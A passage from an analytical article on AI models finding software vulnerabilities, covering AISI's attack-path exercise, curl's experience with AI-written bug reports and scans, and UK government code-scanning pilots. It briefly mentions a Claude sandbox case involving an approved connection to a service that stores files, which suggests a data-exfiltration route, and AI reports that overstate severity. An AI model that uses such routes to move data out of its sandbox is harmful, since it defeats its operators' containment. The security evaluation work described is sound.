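The graph will show paths that don't exist if, for example, a step needs both a password and a network connection but the software treats either as sufficient. It will also miss any link that isn't in the data, such as one created by an unknown flaw in the software that enforces the permissions. AISI hasn't published enough about its misconfiguration to show whether a permissions graph would have included all five steps. In the Claude sandbox case, a graph that recorded the approved connection to Anthropic's own service could still have missed the danger unless it also recorded that the service would store files for anyone with an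 account.

### From a plausible argument to a demonstration

The three methods in AISI's exercise also produced stronger and weaker evidence. A report from source-code analysis is mainly an argument that each step should work, given what the code appears to do. An engineer can strengthen that argument by checking the settings and permissions on the running system. The strongest evidence is a demonstration in which someone with the owner's permission carries out the whole attack path in a safe copy of the system.

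Each new piece of evidence changes the odds that a path is feasible:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | feasible) / P(evidence | not feasible).

Suppose one in five ideas for an attack path is feasible. A model that reads the code reports 90 per cent of the feasible ones but also 45 per cent of the others. An engineer's configuration check confirms 95 per cent of feasible paths and, by mistake, 10 per cent of infeasible ones. A demonstration succeeds for 70 per cent of feasible paths and appears to succeed for 0.5 per cent of the rest, perhaps because the copy has a fault that the original lacks. If the errors at each stage are independent, these invented figures give:

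| Latest evidence | Chance that the path is feasible |
|---|---|
| Somebody suggests it | 20% |
| A model reports it after reading the code | 33% |
| A configuration check supports it | 83% |
| A demonstration succeeds | 99.8% |
| The demonstration fails instead | 59% |

A successful demonstration is almost conclusive evidence that an attack path is feasible, but even after a failed one, the path is more likely feasible than not. AISI's agent could have failed on a feasible path because it ran out of tokens, stopped too early or needed something missing from the staging copy. AISI thinks bigger token budgets could have produced more findings. The *ExploitGym* results suggest similar caution, because a flaw that Mythos Preview had failed to exploit was still more likely than not to be exploitable.

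The reason for a failure matters more than the failure itself. If the system refuses a request the path requires because of a rule that applies to every ordinary user, that path is closed for as long as the rule stays in place. If the agent stopped making progress, the defender has learned more about the agent than about the path.

AISI showed that the five steps worked and that an ordinary user could take them, but not how likely anyone was to try them. Part of its monitoring detected some of the agent's behaviour, so a real attacker who could complete the path might still have been caught and soon lost access.

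### What false reports cost curl

AISI asked for its reports and had staff to check them, whereas the maintainers of curl, a code library for transferring data, have received AI-written reports from strangers. They used to run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report real vulnerabilities, but closed it after receiving many worthless AI-written reports, which maintainers call "slop". Around March 2026, they began receiving good reports made with AI, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer.

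A bounty can encourage people to send low-quality AI-written reports because the maintainers have to check them. Suppose a bounty pays $500 and an AI-written report has a 2 per cent chance of being right. Each report is worth $10 on average to the sender, who may have spent a minute on it. If checking a report takes three hours, the maintainers spend an average of 150 hours for every real vulnerability they find.

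Accurate reports also take time to review, and by May curl was getting a high volume of them. In July, the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg wrote that the reports had "sucked all the air out the room" and that the maintainers could now return to neglected code and new features. He called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He saw no sign that it had hurt users, but said it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. A serious report sent that month would have had to wait unless someone made an exception.

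By October, 22 curl vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). One was rated high, a rating curl had given to only two others since 2021, and the maintainers brought the release forward to fix it. Stenberg doesn't say whether AI found it. Still, a project can't ignore all tedious reports, because it could miss a vulnerability this serious.

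Since 26 October, curl has required people to submit reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, while more serious reports stay private until there is a fix, according to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Anyone can now help check the minor reports. Attackers can also read them and can sometimes combine minor flaws into a serious attack, but a small team may reasonably prefer that risk to a backlog it can't clear.

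### One scan and what it missed

The Mythos Preview scan of curl in May 2026 listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team decided that one was a low-severity flaw, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug, according to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. Epoch AI's count of four false positives therefore includes the ordinary bug, a genuine fault with no security consequences. The three false positives described limitations that curl's documentation already explained to programmers. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

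Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been mainly marketing. He acknowledged that his evidence came from one heavily checked project. Other AI tools had already searched it, leading to between two and three hundred bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview could therefore find only the bugs that remained.

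However, SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that one later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities that a community effort had found after the scan, four of medium severity and 14 low. One of them dated from 2001. If all 18 were in the code that the model scanned, the model had found at most one of them, or about 6 per cent. At that detection rate, a scan that found nothing would hardly have changed the chance that curl contained another vulnerability.

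By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In May, the total the project had published in its whole history was 188.

### Why 89 per cent agreement can become 9 per cent

Anthropic's figure for the accuracy of its models' reports is much more encouraging. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 vulnerability reports. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure is about 85 to 93 per cent.

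In November, curl provided a comparison. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks important open-source projects. Anthropic's analysis had rated one of them medium and 44 low. The maintainers disagreed with most of the ratings:

| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
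| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The finding that Anthropic had rated medium was one of the five that curl accepted as low. The two sides therefore agreed exactly on four of the 45, or 9 per cent. The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

These two figures measure different things. Stenberg didn't know exactly which model the scanner used, and curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. The most obvious faults in curl had also been fixed long before, so the scanner was reporting borderline cases, which are much harder to rate consistently than severe flaws.

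The scanner's accuracy also depends on how errors are counted. Of its 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 40 weren't vulnerabilities, but all 45 of its ratings were within one level of curl's if "no vulnerability" counts as the level below "low". To estimate how much checking its own reports will need, an organisation should probably rely more on a sample from its own code than on either figure.

Even so, 41 of the 45 findings identified a real problem. If each finding took three hours to check, that would be 27 hours for each vulnerability but only 3.3 hours for each real problem. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but much too long and "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Some included a patch that was almost exactly right, but more often the fixes needed human work. When he wrote, 11 of the bugs were still waiting, and he was thinking of leaving the programme if the findings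 stayed so trivial.

### Scanning code across the UK government

In spring 2026, the British government tried AI scanning on a larger scale. Teams from nine public organisations met weekly for a month to scan government code that was already public. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The total includes weaknesses that departments already knew about and had protected in other ways, and the £13,000 excludes the participants' time.

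One critical flaw would have let an outsider run code on the automated system that supports an important government digital service. The system's protection against unknown contributors didn't cover that attack path.

Several teams tried to reduce false reports before a person saw them. One team passed each piece of code through six AI stages, each challenging the previous stage's conclusions. In one case, the agent lowered a rating after finding that a backup mechanism was in place, the kind of check that the source-code reviews at AISI had often lacked. A team member still read every line and checked whether the weakness was exposed. Another team ran ordinary scanning tools first, then had models combine the results into possible attack paths and judge whether they would work.

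The Centre concluded that this structure mattered more than the choice of model, and that many models near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. Fort's experiments with cheap models suggested the same. AISI's exercise supports part of this, because every model it used found something worth fixing. But the most capable models were the ones that combined several flaws and reached unauthorised data. A cheaper model may therefore be good enough at listing weaknesses but miss an attack path that combines them.

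The government then extended the work to more departments and to private code. The two pilots together became Project Dromos, which produced 1,352 findings from 548 code repositories in 18 departments (Chapman, 2026, *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*). If that total includes the first 407, the second pilot added 945. Departments have fixed all the critical flaws, and the government has set aside another £24 million to expand the programme. At £32 in tokens per finding, that would cover 750,000 findings, so most of the money will presumably go on something else, such as people to check and repair the flaws.

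The total of 1,352 findings is hard to interpret because the government hasn't published how many fell into each severity level. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) described them more carefully, as more than a thousand "potential" vulnerabilities. If 11 per cent were real vulnerabilities, as with curl, there would be about 150. The true share is probably higher, since teams in the first pilot filtered their results and most government code has had far less scrutiny than curl.

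In November, an independent researcher found more than 100 serious flaws in UK government code (Lojo, *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code*, 2026). Either the pilots had already scanned that code and missed many serious flaws, or the 548 repositories they scanned were too few to cover the government's serious weaknesses.
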